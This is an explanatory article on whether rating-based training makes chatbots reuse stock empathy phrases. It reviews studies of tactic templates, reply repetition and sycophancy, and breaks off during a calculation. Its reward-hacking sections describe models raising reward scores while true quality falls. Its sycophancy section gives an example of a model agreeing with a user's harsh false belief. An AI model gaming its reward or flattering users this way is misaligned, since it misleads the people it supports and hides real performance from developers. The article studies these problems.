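# Stock empathy phrases in AI support conversations: whether training on ratings produces them, and how to tell them from real support

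## What a stock empathy phrase is and how models learn from ratings

Many people now talk about grief, worry and loneliness with large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The replies tend to sound alike. They express sorrow, restate the problem, assure the person that the feeling is understandable, and then give advice. People who score such replies in experiments usually find them more empathic than replies by humans. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) cites two reviews in which nearly every comparison had this result. Critics suspect that human judges rated caring phrases highly during training, and that the models now produce them whether or not they help anyone.

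Suppose someone writes, "My dad's funeral is on Friday and my brother just told me he isn't coming. I'm supposed to give the eulogy and I can't get past the first line." One reply is, "I'm so sorry you're going through this. What you're feeling is completely understandable, and there's no right way to cope. Be gentle with yourself, and remember you're not alone." Another is, "You have to get through Friday without your brother, and that would make the first line hard for anyone to write. You could leave the opening for last. What did your dad do that nobody else's dad did? You could write that down tonight and build from there."

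The reply that begins "I'm so sorry" consists of stock empathy phrases, which are caring sentences that would fit almost any distressed message unchanged. The same reply would suit a failed exam or a frightening diagnosis. The reply about the brother has high specificity, meaning that it depends on what this particular person said, so it would make no sense as a reply to anyone else.

Both replies contain validation, which means telling someone that their feelings are understandable or normal. "Completely understandable" is a stock version, while "that would stall anyone's first line" refers to what caused the person's difficulty. Counting every validating sentence would therefore overcount stock phrases. Specific replies don't always help, since someone who wanted only a kind word at midnight might prefer the generic reply to a writing exercise.

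Chatbot researchers worried about generic replies well before the current models. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) reports a study in which crowd workers judged whether each reply made sense and then whether it was specific to its context. "That's nice" makes sense as a reply to "I love tennis", for example, but could follow dozens of other remarks. To show why the second question mattered, the researchers built a trivial bot that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Workers judged 70% of its replies sensible, more than for a real chatbot of the time, and none specific. The workers also agreed less about specificity than about sense (66% against 76%), so even this simple label is noisy.

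*Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020) offers a test that needs no crowd workers: try to guess the original message from the reply. The same idea has a mathematical form, which Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, used to choose between candidate replies:

log p(reply | message) − log p(reply)

The left-hand term measures how probable the reply is after this message, and the right-hand term measures how probable it is in general. A reply that is equally likely after every message scores zero. For emotional support, the comparison has to include only distressed messages, because "I'm so sorry you're going through this" rarely follows a request for a recipe and would look quite specific if compared across all conversations.

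### Three levels of repetition

Replies can repeat one another's words, sentence patterns or tactics. Repeated words are the easiest to spot, because the same string, such as "you're not alone", keeps appearing. A repeated sentence pattern keeps its structure while the details change, as in "It's understandable to feel *this* when *that* happens". A tactic is what part of a supportive reply does for the reader, such as validating, paraphrasing, advising or asking. Gueorguieva and colleagues sort tactics into ten kinds. A template is an order of tactics that recurs across many replies, even if the wording differs.

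A model's replies can vary in wording but still say much the same thing. In 2015, Li, Galley and colleagues found that a technique for diversifying replies produced "I haven't a clue" in place of "I don't know". Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, found the same pattern on a larger scale in Olmo 3, a family of openly released models. On a creative-writing task, one version's score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 during training, while its score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A developer who banned "I'm so sorry" might therefore get replies that use new words but follow the same template.

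Using a template also doesn't mean the support is bad. Gueorguieva and colleagues use the word as a description, not a judgement. They add that the replies they studied differ from a recorded voicemail message because the models refer back to what the person wrote.

### From predicting text to pleasing raters

Developers build a chat model in stages, and caring phrases could enter at any of them.

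The first stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. The resulting base model continues text but doesn't reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example in which a large base model receives the opening words of a sentence about the US president in 2006, supplies the name, and then drifts into unrelated dates and scraps of web pages. Developers next fine-tune the model on example replies so that it answers like an assistant. If those examples open with condolences, the model will learn to do the same before anyone has rated its replies.

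To collect ratings, the developer then pays or asks people, called raters, to read two replies to the same message and choose the better one. The rater is usually not the recipient, the person who asked for support. The two have different needs, and much of the dispute over stock phrases is about that difference.

Raters are too slow and expensive to judge every reply during training, so developers train a reward model on their comparisons. It gives any reply *y* a score *r(y)*, fitted so that the difference between two scores predicts the raters' choice:

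P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two replies have equal scores, raters should pick each one half the time. If one reply scores a point higher, they should pick it about 73% of the time, and if it scores three points higher, about 95%.

In the last stage, optimisation, the chat model writes many replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chat model to make high-scoring replies more probable. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Lambert notes that the earlier fine-tuning pushes the model towards particular words one token at a time, whereas optimisation against a reward model works on whole replies and on the contrast between better and worse ones. As a result, when a reply with good advice and a stock opening scores well, both can become more probable, even if only the advice raised the score.

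*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes the same sequence of feedback, reward model and optimisation, usually called RLHF. Some developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the chat model directly from pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Others replace the human raters with an LLM judge, a language model that scores or compares replies, sometimes against a written list of criteria. All of these are forms of preference training, because each adjusts a model towards replies that raters, or a model of raters, prefer.

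Lambert illustrates what this training contributes with two replies to someone panicking about a presentation. The blunt reply opens with "You'll be fine." The warm one opens with "That sounds really stressful, and it's a normal reaction", validation that would fit thousands of other messages, and then gives concrete advice. Lambert considers this warm style much of what preference training adds to a model. But in the same book, Lambert lists pet phrases such as "Certainly!" among the common signs that developers have optimised too hard, and calls the exact source of such failures an open question.

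### Reward hacking and mode collapse

A reward model stands in for something that nobody can measure directly. Reward hacking means raising the score used in training without achieving what the score was meant to measure. Casper and colleagues attribute this possibility to the difference between what is good and what people rate highly. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) also gives a stricter definition, in which true quality must fall as the score rises. The survey lists "politeness inflation" among the surface tricks that can raise a score. This shows that specialists consider the mechanism plausible for kind language, but not that it occurs in support conversations.

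*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) illustrates what the evidence should look like if training on ratings produces stock phrases. The researchers trained a model to write counselling replies, using a reward model built from clinical psychologists' preferences. The reward score kept rising, but the model's score on MindEval, a separate benchmark of mental health conversations scored from 1 to 6, peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37. It fell most on the criterion for natural, unformulaic language. During the same run, the share of replies that opened with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%.

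One "Okay" does no harm, as the authors say, but repeating it out of habit is a flaw. Their experiment is relevant to stock sympathy but does not settle the question. The patterns they caught included long restatements of what the patient had said, unprompted reassurance, stacked questions and lectures on psychology. MindEval also uses one language model as the patient and another as the judge, so no human recipient took part.

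Switching to an LLM judge with explicit criteria does not remove the problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, after training, a model beat its starting version when judges applied the criteria but lost to it when comparable judges compared overall quality.

Mode collapse happens when a model's output concentrates on a few typical answers even though many others would be good. It often accompanies reward hacking, but either can occur alone. For example, a model that gave everyone the same excellent reply would show mode collapse without reward hacking. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) explains that ordinary testing misses mode collapse because each reply, scored by itself, is good on whatever the test measures, and the loss of variety appears only across a large set of replies. A rater who sees one "I'm so sorry you're going through this" can't tell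 that the next thousand people will get the same phrase.

### Empty is different from false

People often mix complaints about stock phrases with complaints about sycophancy, which in its plain sense means agreeing with a user who is wrong. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) defines it more strictly, as repeating a user's false claim despite giving the right answer when the question is neutral. The paper treats exaggerated praise of the user as a separate behaviour. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that also covers conversations without a right answer. The user must express a belief, preference or self-image, the reply must shift towards it, and the shift must damage the reply's honesty or judgement, for instance by leaving a doubtful premise unexamined. Warmth and empathy alone do not count as sycophancy under this test.

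"I'm so sorry you're going through this" passes that test. It is empty but not false. If the writer had added that the brother never loved their father, the reply "You're right, he never did" would be sycophantic and also very specific. So making replies more specific does not prevent flattery.

*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) defines sycophancy more broadly, as excessive protection of the user's self-image, and counts emotional validation without critique as one form of it. On open-ended requests for advice, eight models gave such validation in 76% of cases, compared with 22% for human replies. These rates don't show whether the validation was deserved, as it plainly would be for someone preparing a eulogy.

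Sycophancy and empathy are easier to separate by definition than in people's perceptions of a chatbot. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) found a link between how sycophantic and how empathic a chatbot seems, and warns that the qualities that make it feel understanding may also make it sycophantic.

### Four claims inside the charge

The accusation that stock sympathy is reward hacking bundles together four claims:

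1. Models converge on stock empathy phrases.
2. Raters and reward models favour those phrases.
3. Training on the resulting scores causes the convergence.
4. Recipients find the phrases hollow.

People are formulaic about grief too, so testing whether models converge on similar replies requires a comparison with human supporters. The claim that models converge would be wrong if a large sample of replies, from several models to many different messages, were no more repetitive than the human replies. The result may differ for wording and structure, because models could vary their words and still share a template.

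Raters may not favour the phrases even if well-rated replies contain them, because those replies may also be longer, better organised or fuller of advice. Researchers can isolate the phrase's effect by adding it to a reply or removing it, leaving the rest unchanged, and comparing the scores. If the scores don't change, the phrase only appeared alongside the qualities that raters favoured.

There are strong alternative explanations for stock phrases besides training on ratings. Chatbots in 2015 fell back on "I don't know" without any preference training. Li, Galley and colleagues attributed this partly to how common the phrase was in the training data and partly to an objective that rewarded safe guesses. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) shows that fine-tuning on example replies can also cause collapse, a loss of variety in a model's output. Karouzos and colleagues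 measured this loss after each stage of training. In one line of Olmo 3 models, fine-tuning on examples removed 62% of the base model's variety of meaning and preference training removed another 4%. In a second line, with broader training data, the figures were 38% and 23%. None of their fifteen tasks was emotional support, so the figures do not transfer directly, but they show why it matters to compare a model just before preference training with the same model after it. If stock phrases are already as frequent before that stage as after it, the ratings did not cause them.

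Whether stock empathy phrases are hollow depends on how they affect the people who receive them. The claim that they are hollow would fail if people who had asked for support felt as well understood, and coped as well, when replies to their own messages included the phrases as when they did not. Third-party ratings cannot settle this, however many there are, because the criticism is that raters and recipients want different things. A single reading may not settle it either, because a sentence that comforts someone the first time could irritate them by the tenth.

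If stock empathy phrases help the people who receive them, "reward hacking" is the wrong name, even if the other three claims hold. Raters would have liked something that helps, and training would have produced more of it. The sameness might still be worth fixing, but it would be a case of mode collapse.

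## The template that single replies share

Gueorguieva and colleagues tested twice, with six models in all, whether models converge on one form of support. They labeled what each part of a reply does and compared the labels with those for human replies. Most of the model replies opened by restating the person's situation and validating the feeling, moved on to advice or information, and then alternated between encouragement and more advice. Human replies followed this order much less often, though the size of the difference depends heavily on who wrote them.

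### The ten tactics

Gueorguieva and colleagues started from behaviours that psychologists had already linked to empathy and social support. Three raters then read real replies and revised the list until they had ten tactics:

| Tactic | Letter | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional expression | X | Gives the supporter's own reaction | "I'm so sorry" |
| Validation | V | Affirms or normalises the person's feelings | "That makes sense" |
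| Paraphrasing | P | Restates the person's situation or feelings | "You said you just left your job" |
| Empowerment | E | Praises the person's strength or ability | "You've got this" |
| Reappraisal | R | Offers another way to see the situation | "It wasn't your fault" |
| Advice | A | Suggests something to do | "Definitely talk to your boss" |
| Information | I | Gives facts or resources | "Migraines can be caused by stress" |
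| Self-disclosure | – | Shares the supporter's own experience | "That happened to me too" |
| Assistance | – | Offers personal help | "I'm here for you" |
| Questioning | – | Asks about the person or the situation | "How are you feeling?" |

In the patterns below, each letter stands for a tactic. Self-disclosure, assistance and questioning have no letter because none of the patterns includes them. The researchers also noticed thanks, religious statements and terms of endearment, but left them out because even the human writers rarely used them. Less than 3% of the text in either study fell outside the ten tactics.

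Each label applies to a phrase, so one sentence can contain several tactics. In the labelling instructions for the larger study, "I'm sorry" is emotional expression and "you're going through that" is paraphrasing. "You're not alone" counts as validation. By these rules, the stock phrase "I'm so sorry you're going through this" contains a paraphrase, even though it restates nothing that the person said. A high rate of paraphrasing therefore doesn't prove that replies engage with the details of a message.

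### How often people and models use each tactic

For Study 1, the researchers took 101 Reddit posts about relationships, family and friends, work or school, travel, and mental health. They paid 27 people with degrees in psychology or related fields to write 290 replies. Three models (GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5) each answered every post, which made 303 model replies. Raters labelled all of them by hand.

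Study 2 used 1,000 Reddit posts. The human reply to each was the most upvoted comment of at least 100 words. Later versions of the same models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3) wrote 2,962 replies. That was too much text to label by hand, so another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, labelled it.

In Study 1, each model paraphrased in at least 97% of its replies, validated in at least 90% and gave advice in at least 89%. The human writers paraphrased and advised almost as often, in 91% and 89% of replies. They differed more from the models in rarer tactics, such as self-disclosure, which appeared in 17% of human replies and no model replies. Depending on the model, 1% to 11% of its replies asked a question and 0% to 11% offered help.

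A single model reply used about as many different tactics as a human one (5.1 to 5.5 on average, compared with 5.5 for people), but the models kept using the same five or so. How often models used each tactic correlated closely with how often people did (0.94 to 0.98), which suggests that models exaggerate habits human writers already have. *HEART* (2026), a benchmark with its own list of 15 support strategies, also found that models rely on a narrower set than people do.

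In Study 2 the models still paraphrased in at least 95% of replies and validated in at least 89%. They gave advice less often, in about 55% of replies for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 and 81% for Qwen3. The Reddit commenters wrote very differently from the paid writers. They disclosed something about themselves in 68% of their comments, and they paraphrased, validated and advised less. The correlation between the two human groups' use of tactics was only 0.37, compared with 0.85 to 0.89 between successive versions of the same model.

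### How the patterns work

Tactic frequencies say nothing about order. To study order, Gueorguieva and colleagues turned each reply into a string of letters, one per tactic, and counted several pieces of advice in a row as a single A. They then searched the strings with regular expressions, a notation that programmers use to describe patterns in text. Pattern 1 is:

`^X?[PV]+[XE]?[AIP]+`

- `^` means that the match must begin at the start of the reply.
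- `X?` allows one emotional expression but doesn't require it.
- `[PV]+` requires at least one letter from the set P and V, and accepts any run of them, such as P, VP or PVPV.
- `[XE]?` allows one emotional expression or one empowering statement.
- `[AIP]+` requires at least one letter from the set A, I and P, and again accepts any run of them.

Suppose a supporter writes, "I'm so sorry that your brother isn't coming. It's understandable that you're stuck on the first line. You're stronger than you think. You could begin with a favourite memory. Stories are usually easier to write than summaries. The pain will ease with time. You're not alone."

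"I'm so sorry" is coded X and "your brother isn't coming" is coded P. "It's understandable" is V and "you're stuck on the first line" is P. The remaining sentences are E, A, I, R and V, in that order, so the code for the whole reply is XPVPEAIRV. In Pattern 1, `X?` matches the X, `[PV]+` matches PVP, `[XE]?` matches the E, and `[AIP]+` matches AI. The match stops at R, which Pattern 1 doesn't allow at that point.

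The pattern matches seven of the nine letters, so its coverage within this reply is 7/9, or 78%. Coverage across replies is the share of all replies that match. Suppose the sample held just one other reply: "When my mum died I couldn't write hers either. Start with a joke." It begins with self-disclosure, so it doesn't match, and coverage across replies is 50%. Coverage within replies stays at 78% because the average includes only the replies that match.

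Longer patterns cover more of each reply but match fewer replies. The researchers used a search program to propose extensions that balanced coverage against the number of matches, then chose among the best candidates by eye. Pattern 5, the longest, adds two rounds of `[VXER]+[AIP]+` to Pattern 1, so after the opening, a reply alternates between reassurance and practical content. A reply that ends early still counts if one of the shorter patterns covers all of it.

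### How many replies fit

| Writer | Replies matching Pattern 1 | Replies matching Pattern 5 | Share of each matching reply covered by Pattern 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: people | 61.0% | 40.3% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 88.1% | 83.2% | 84.8% |
| Llama 3.1 | 92.1% | 85.1% | 89.5% |
| Qwen2.5 | 91.1% | 90.1% | 92.1% |
| Study 2: people | 11.7% | 6.4% | 90.3% |
| GPT-4o | 71.9% | 68.9% | 87.7% |
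| Llama 3.3 | 87.9% | 82.9% | 91.3% |
| Qwen3 | 61.9% | 59.9% | 81.1% |

Pattern 5 thus matched 83–90% of model replies and 40% of human replies in Study 1, and 60–83% against 6.4% in Study 2.

These differences are large, but Pattern 5 is less strict than it looks. Once a reply has matched Pattern 1, any further mixture of the seven lettered tactics will also fit, because `[VXER]+` and `[AIP]+` together accept all of them. Only a question, an offer of help or a self-disclosure can break the match. Qwen2.5 asked questions and offered help in about 1% of replies each, and its match rate fell by only one percentage point between Pattern 1 and Pattern 5, compared with 21 points for humans in Study 1.

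The result amounts to two habits. Models paraphrase and validate before doing anything else, except perhaps expressing sympathy, and they rarely ask questions, offer help or talk about themselves. The template looks like a long script in a fixed order partly because of the notation.

Pattern 1 also doesn't require advice, because its last set includes paraphrasing. "It's understandable that you're feeling overwhelmed" is coded as VP, which is enough to match the whole pattern. In Study 2, Llama 3.3 gave advice in 54.6% of replies and information in 19.6%, so at most 74.2% contained either. But 87.9% matched Pattern 1, so at least 13.7% matched it without giving advice or information.

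### Whether the comparison is fair

The researchers built the patterns on Study 1, so the high match rates there could reflect patterns tailored to that sample. Study 2 is a better test because it applied the same patterns to new posts and new models. Match rates barely changed for Llama, but fell by 14 points for GPT and 30 for Qwen. Most of the Qwen drop was already present in Pattern 1, so many Qwen3 replies opened differently. A template that was nearly universal in one version of a model can evidently become less common in the next.

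The human baseline is harder to establish. The writers in Study 1 had studied psychology, and some had probably learned to reflect and validate before advising. The researchers asked them to write as a close friend would and to give their best empathic response. Some may also have used AI, since the researchers removed only the obvious cases. If so, the true human rate is below 40%.

The Reddit comments have the opposite problem. Nobody asked the commenters to be empathic, and people often answer a stranger's post because they've been through something similar. A good story may also get more upvotes than a careful paraphrase. The 6.4% rate might therefore reflect how people write on Reddit as much as how they support each other in general.

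In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) asked 968 American adults to comfort a chatbot that played someone with a family or work problem. The researchers applied the five patterns to these conversations. Pattern 1 appeared in 12.5% of them, and each of the other four in less than 5%. They used a different labelling method and looked at whole conversations, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable with those for single replies. Still, 12.5% is close to the 11.7% for Reddit comments and far from the 61% for the psychology graduates. People with relevant training seem to use this opening much more often than ordinary people do, so the template looks like an exaggerated version of a professional convention.

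Models and people also received different instructions. The prompt told the models to act as peer supporters and write an "appropriate and empathic response" of 100 to 150 words, while the human writers had no word limit. A tight limit could make replies uniform by itself, but 83% of GPT-4 Turbo's replies matched Pattern 5 even though the model did not keep to the limit. Its replies averaged 234 words, the same as the human replies in Study 1, and varied almost as much in length.

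Asking for empathy doesn't fully explain the style either. In *One Question, Four Voices*, Ni, Park and colleagues (2026) asked doctors and GPT-4 to imagine the caregiver in their office and give an answer that was "both empathetic and accurate". They compared the answers to 85 questions from a forum for people caring for relatives with dementia. The doctors wrote short answers that concentrated on advice, while GPT-4 wrote long, formal and highly structured ones. A second version of the chatbot could search more than 50,000 forum posts and their comments before replying, but its style was almost the same.

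Human replies also vary in ways that an honest chatbot can't copy. For example, a chatbot that wrote "I lost my dad last year too" would be lying. *When AI Says "I have been in similar situations"* (2026) reports that models told to sound like peers still used much less personal narrative than human peers did. A fairer comparison might remove self-disclosure from the human replies before checking how many fit the template. Being a chatbot doesn't prevent a model from asking questions, however.

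The labels are noisy. On the Study 1 replies, the automatic labeller's average F1 score against human labels was 0.70. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and mistaken labels. The score was 0.84 for advice, but 0.59 for validation and 0.45 for reappraisal. Human raters disagreed too. Their sequences averaged about 10.6 tactics, and it took an average of 3.7 changes to turn one rater's sequence for a reply into another's. Many of these errors don't affect the match, because the patterns treat P and V as interchangeable at the start, and A, I and P as interchangeable later. Labelling noise could explain a difference of a few points between two models, but not the gap between 60% and 6%.

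### Newer models

The six models in these studies date from 2024 and 2025, and developers have changed their models a lot since then. As well as recruiting people, Kumar and colleagues had four models, including some later ones, play the supporter. They ran 20 conversations per model in each of five scenarios, using GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

Their novelty measure compares the meaning of messages rather than the order of tactics. A language model converts each message into a list of numbers called an embedding, and messages with similar meanings get similar lists. For every supporter message, the researchers found the most similar message from a different supporter in the same scenario. Novelty is one minus that similarity, so a score near zero means that another supporter wrote nearly the same thing.

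The four newer models scored similarly, averaging between 0.178 and 0.203, while randomly chosen human conversations averaged 0.44. The models were therefore much more repetitive than people.

Skill could explain part of this gap, since there may be fewer good ways than bad ways to comfort someone. The human conversations with the top 10% of empathy scores had lower novelty, between 0.349 and 0.382. But the models' novelty scores were only a little over half of that, so most of the gap remains even when they are compared with the most skilled people.

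The human score compares replies from different people, while each model's score compares 20 runs of the same model. One person who comforted 20 strangers about the same problem would also repeat themselves. But this comparison is still the relevant one for anyone worried about stock phrases, because a single model answers millions of people.

Kumar and colleagues report that the models converged on similar tactics as well as similar phrasing. The novelty scores can't show whether the tactics still come in the order that Gueorguieva and colleagues found. Qwen3 had moved far from Qwen2.5, so the exact match rates for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 may not hold for their successors. The evidence that models' replies are alike is stronger than the evidence that they follow this particular template. *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue* (2026) found that models also reuse a narrow set of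 tactics as a single conversation goes on.

### Shared order and shared phrases

A reply can follow the template without containing any stock phrases. Of the two replies to the person who couldn't begin a eulogy, the generic one ("I'm so sorry you're going through this. What you're feeling is completely understandable...") becomes XPVAV, and the specific one ("You have to get through Friday without your brother...") becomes P, V, A, a question, and A. Both match Pattern 1. The specific reply would match Pattern 5 from beginning to end if it didn't ask what the father did that nobody else's dad did.

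The 83–90% in Study 1 shows that models make similar moves in a similar order. It is not the share of replies that said "I'm so sorry", because sympathy is also optional in the patterns. Researchers would have to compare the wording to find out whether models use the same words.

For *Linguistic Comparison of AI- and Human-Written Responses to Online Mental Health Queries*, Saha, Jain and De Choudhury (2025) collected 24,114 posts and 138,758 human replies from 55 mental health communities on Reddit, then had GPT-4 Turbo reply to the same posts. Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B gave similar results. The models received only the text of each post, without the request for empathy that Gueorguieva and colleagues had used.

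The GPT-4 Turbo replies repeated words 67% more than the human replies and were 57% closer to the average reply of their group. They were also longer, which probably explains some of both results, since a longer text has more chances to repeat words and to include common ones. In the researchers' close reading of 50 posts, most model replies acknowledged the person's difficulties before giving support and information. The model often made the same suggestions, such as seeing a therapist or joining a support group. Human commenters were more likely to ask follow-up questions or to develop one suggestion through their own story.

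Yet the model replies were also 21% closer in meaning to the post they answered. They can still be generic, because a reply can describe the person's problem accurately and contain the same reassurance and advice as every other reply. Someone who writes about panic attacks at work gets a reply about panic attacks at work, with the usual reassurance and referral to a therapist. Closeness to the post is therefore a poor test of whether the caring sentences are specific.

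*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) looked for repetition within and between models on tasks other than emotional support. Each model answered 100 open-ended requests 50 times each. For 79% of the requests, the average similarity between one model's answers was above 0.8 on a scale where 1 means identical. Different models also shared exact wording. Asked to describe a phone case, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two Qwen models produced the same nine-word motto for a self-help page.

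Jiang and colleagues compared the similarity scores with those for pairs of answers to unrelated requests, which were between 0.1 and 0.2. A better comparison is needed because, as Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, any two sensible answers to the same request will score far higher. Even when answers to one request expressed clearly different ideas, their typical similarity was about 0.7, and 20–32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original data exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so a real effect remains, but it's smaller than it first appeared. The same researchers tested 15 newer models on a narrower task, writing metaphors, and found an average similarity of 0.805 within each model.

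Neither paper had a human baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one, but suspected that most of the submissions came from language models. The models' most common metaphor for time was a river, which is also one of the oldest human ones, so the models may just share a human habit. The people in Kumar and colleagues' experiment sent 13 messages that read exactly "I'm sorry to hear that" and another 13 that read "I am so sorry to hear that", but 97.5% of their 16,975 messages were unique.

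Replies can also share grammar, which is a looser similarity than exact wording but a closer one than shared tactics. In *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) replaced every word with its part of speech and looked for recurring sequences of four to eight. By this method, "I'm so sorry you're going through this" and "I'm very proud you're sticking with that" have the same pattern: pronoun, verb, adverb, adjective, pronoun, verb, verb, preposition, determiner. The method can detect a sentence pattern reused with different words, but it can't distinguish sympathy from congratulation.

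Shaib and colleagues looked for repeated grammatical sequences mainly in summaries of film reviews, news and medical research, and found that models repeated them more than human writers did. In one test, about 97% of the film summaries by the open model OLMo contained at least one common six-word grammatical sequence. Making the model's word choices more random hardly changed this figure. Increasing randomness may therefore not remove formulaic sentences, although the study did not examine replies to people seeking comfort.

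The researchers also searched OLMo's training data, which its developers had published, and found that 76% of the repeated sequences in model text were among the common sequences in the pretraining data, compared with 35% for human-written text. They also examined copies of OLMo saved during training. The earliest copy, saved after 4 billion tokens of pretraining and before any rater had compared the model's replies, already predicted these sequences better than other text.

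## Repetition across the turns of a conversation

A caring sentence can stop helping when the supporter repeats it. Someone who hears that their feelings make sense learns that the supporter isn't judging them, but they learn nothing new if they hear it again a minute later. By the third time, they have usually said something else, and the same assurance may suggest that the supporter missed what they said.

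Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) give an example of this repetition on the project page for *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue*. A person who feels overwhelmed at work first describes the workload, then admits to a fear of looking incompetent, and finally says they don't know where to start. Each time, the model restates the message and calls the feeling understandable. That is a suitable response to the fear, but not knowing where to start is partly a practical problem, and the reply doesn't help with it.

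Experts interviewed for *Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?* (2026) reviewed model replies to ruptures, which are moments when the relationship between a client and a therapist breaks down. Many replies struck them as scripted, following a fixed pattern instead of adapting as the conversation went on. The experts agreed that validation matters but disagreed about whether a given reply used it at the right time. *I Understand How You Feel* (2026) uses the term "over-validation" for validating too early, too often or without enough evidence that the person needs it.

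Repetition isn't always a fault. Kumar and colleagues built an automated coach that encourages people to validate emotions, paraphrase and ask open questions, and discourages unsolicited advice. A supporter who followed the coach faithfully would use the same three tactics in nearly every turn. A count of repeated tactics therefore doesn't measure quality, and it needs to be compared with the same count for human supporters.

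### Labelling the conversations

In the doctoral dissertation *Towards Emotionally-Intelligent AI Systems*, which includes the same study, Zhan (2026) made that comparison using the ten tactics from the research on single replies. A program called a tagger labelled each sentence for whether a given tactic was present, using the reply it came from as context. Zhan trained a separate tagger for each tactic, using 3,164 sentences that a psychologically trained annotator had labelled by hand.

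The tagger's average F1 score was 0.80 on human-written sentences it had not seen in training. It was best at recognising questions (0.94) and advice (0.87) and worst at recognising reappraisal (0.59), which has fewer telltale words.

Zhan then applied the tagger to two collections of conversations:

- **Model supporters:** 322 conversations with 1,719 supporter turns. They came from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and SENSE-7, a collection of supportive conversations with ratings from the users. Three language models read the opening messages, and Zhan kept a conversation if at least two of them judged that the user was looking for emotional support.
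- **Human supporters:** 50 conversations with 315 supporter turns, from a benchmark by Kumar and colleagues.

### How tactic stickiness works

Tactic stickiness is the probability that a tactic used in one supporter turn appears again in the next:

stickiness of tactic T = P(T in this turn | T in the previous turn)

Suppose the person who can't begin the eulogy keeps talking to a chatbot. Its first reply contains emotional expression, validation and advice: "I'm so sorry. Your feelings are valid. You could start with a memory." The person answers that every memory makes them cry, and the chatbot replies with validation and advice: "Crying is completely normal. Try reading it aloud to a friend first." When the person says that the friend would have been their brother, the chatbot replies with validation and a question: "Of course that hurts. What was he like with your dad?"

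Two of the three tactics in the first reply reappear in the second, so stickiness for that pair of turns is 2/3. One of the two tactics in the second reply reappears in the last, so stickiness for that pair is 1/2. The average is 0.58. The question doesn't count because no supporter turn follows it.

Pooling all the tactics instead gives 3 repeats out of 5 chances, or 0.60. Averaging by tactic gives 0.50, because validation returned both times, advice returned one time out of two, and the expression of sorrow never returned. Worked examples in the dissertation's appendix score each turn separately. One reply, for instance, scores 0.50 because the previous turn contained information and advice, and the reply repeated only the advice. Zhan also averages across turns when relating stickiness to users' ratings. Both suggest that stickiness is averaged over pairs of turns, although the headline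 figures could use a different method.

### What the comparison found

The models repeated tactics about twice as often as people did. Zhan also applied three standard measures of similarity to the same pairs of turns:

| Supporter | Pairs of turns | Bigram overlap | BLEU-2 | BERTScore | Tactic stickiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 265 | 0.022 | 0.035 | 0.865 | 0.27 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1,066 | 0.100 | 0.134 | 0.860 | 0.52 |
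| GPT-4 | 228 | 0.089 | 0.127 | 0.858 | 0.56 |
| Llama 2 | 103 | 0.119 | 0.159 | 0.860 | 0.50 |

Bigram overlap measures how many pairs of neighbouring words two turns share. BLEU-2, a metric from machine translation, also counts shared single words. BERTScore compares meaning by turning each word into an embedding that reflects its context, matching it with the most similar word in the other text, and averaging the similarities.

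BERTScore shows no difference between people and models because it compares what words mean rather than what sentences do for the reader. "Crying is completely normal" and "Of course that hurts" both validate, but they share few words. "You could write about your dad and his garden" and "What was your dad like in his garden?" are close in meaning, but one gives advice and the other asks a question. Two turns from the same conversation are also usually about the same subject, whoever wrote them. Raw BERTScores for ordinary English tend to cluster near the top of the scale, which makes a difference harder to detect.

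Of the three standard similarity metrics, only BERTScore misses the repetition entirely, so Zhan's description of it as invisible to such metrics is too strong. Models' bigram overlap was four to five times the human figure, a wider ratio than for stickiness. Length may account for part of this difference. Even so, word overlap shows that something repeats, but not which tactic.

Word overlap may also be the better tool for finding stock phrases. The project page has three sample conversations, each with three replies from a small model without extra training. Seven of the nine replies contain the words "you're not alone in this", and an eighth contains "You're not alone in feeling lost". The same assurance follows a lost promotion, a vague sense of detachment and a redundancy. The researchers chose these samples as illustrations, so they don't show how common the phrase is.

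### How much repetition to expect by chance

A supporter who uses many tactics in every turn will repeat some of them by accident. Zhan doesn't calculate how many, but a rough estimate is possible from figures in the dissertation. Suppose each turn draws its tactics at random, with all ten equally likely and no connection to the turn before. A turn with four tactics would then contain any particular one 40% of the time, so:

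expected stickiness = average number of tactics per turn ÷ 10

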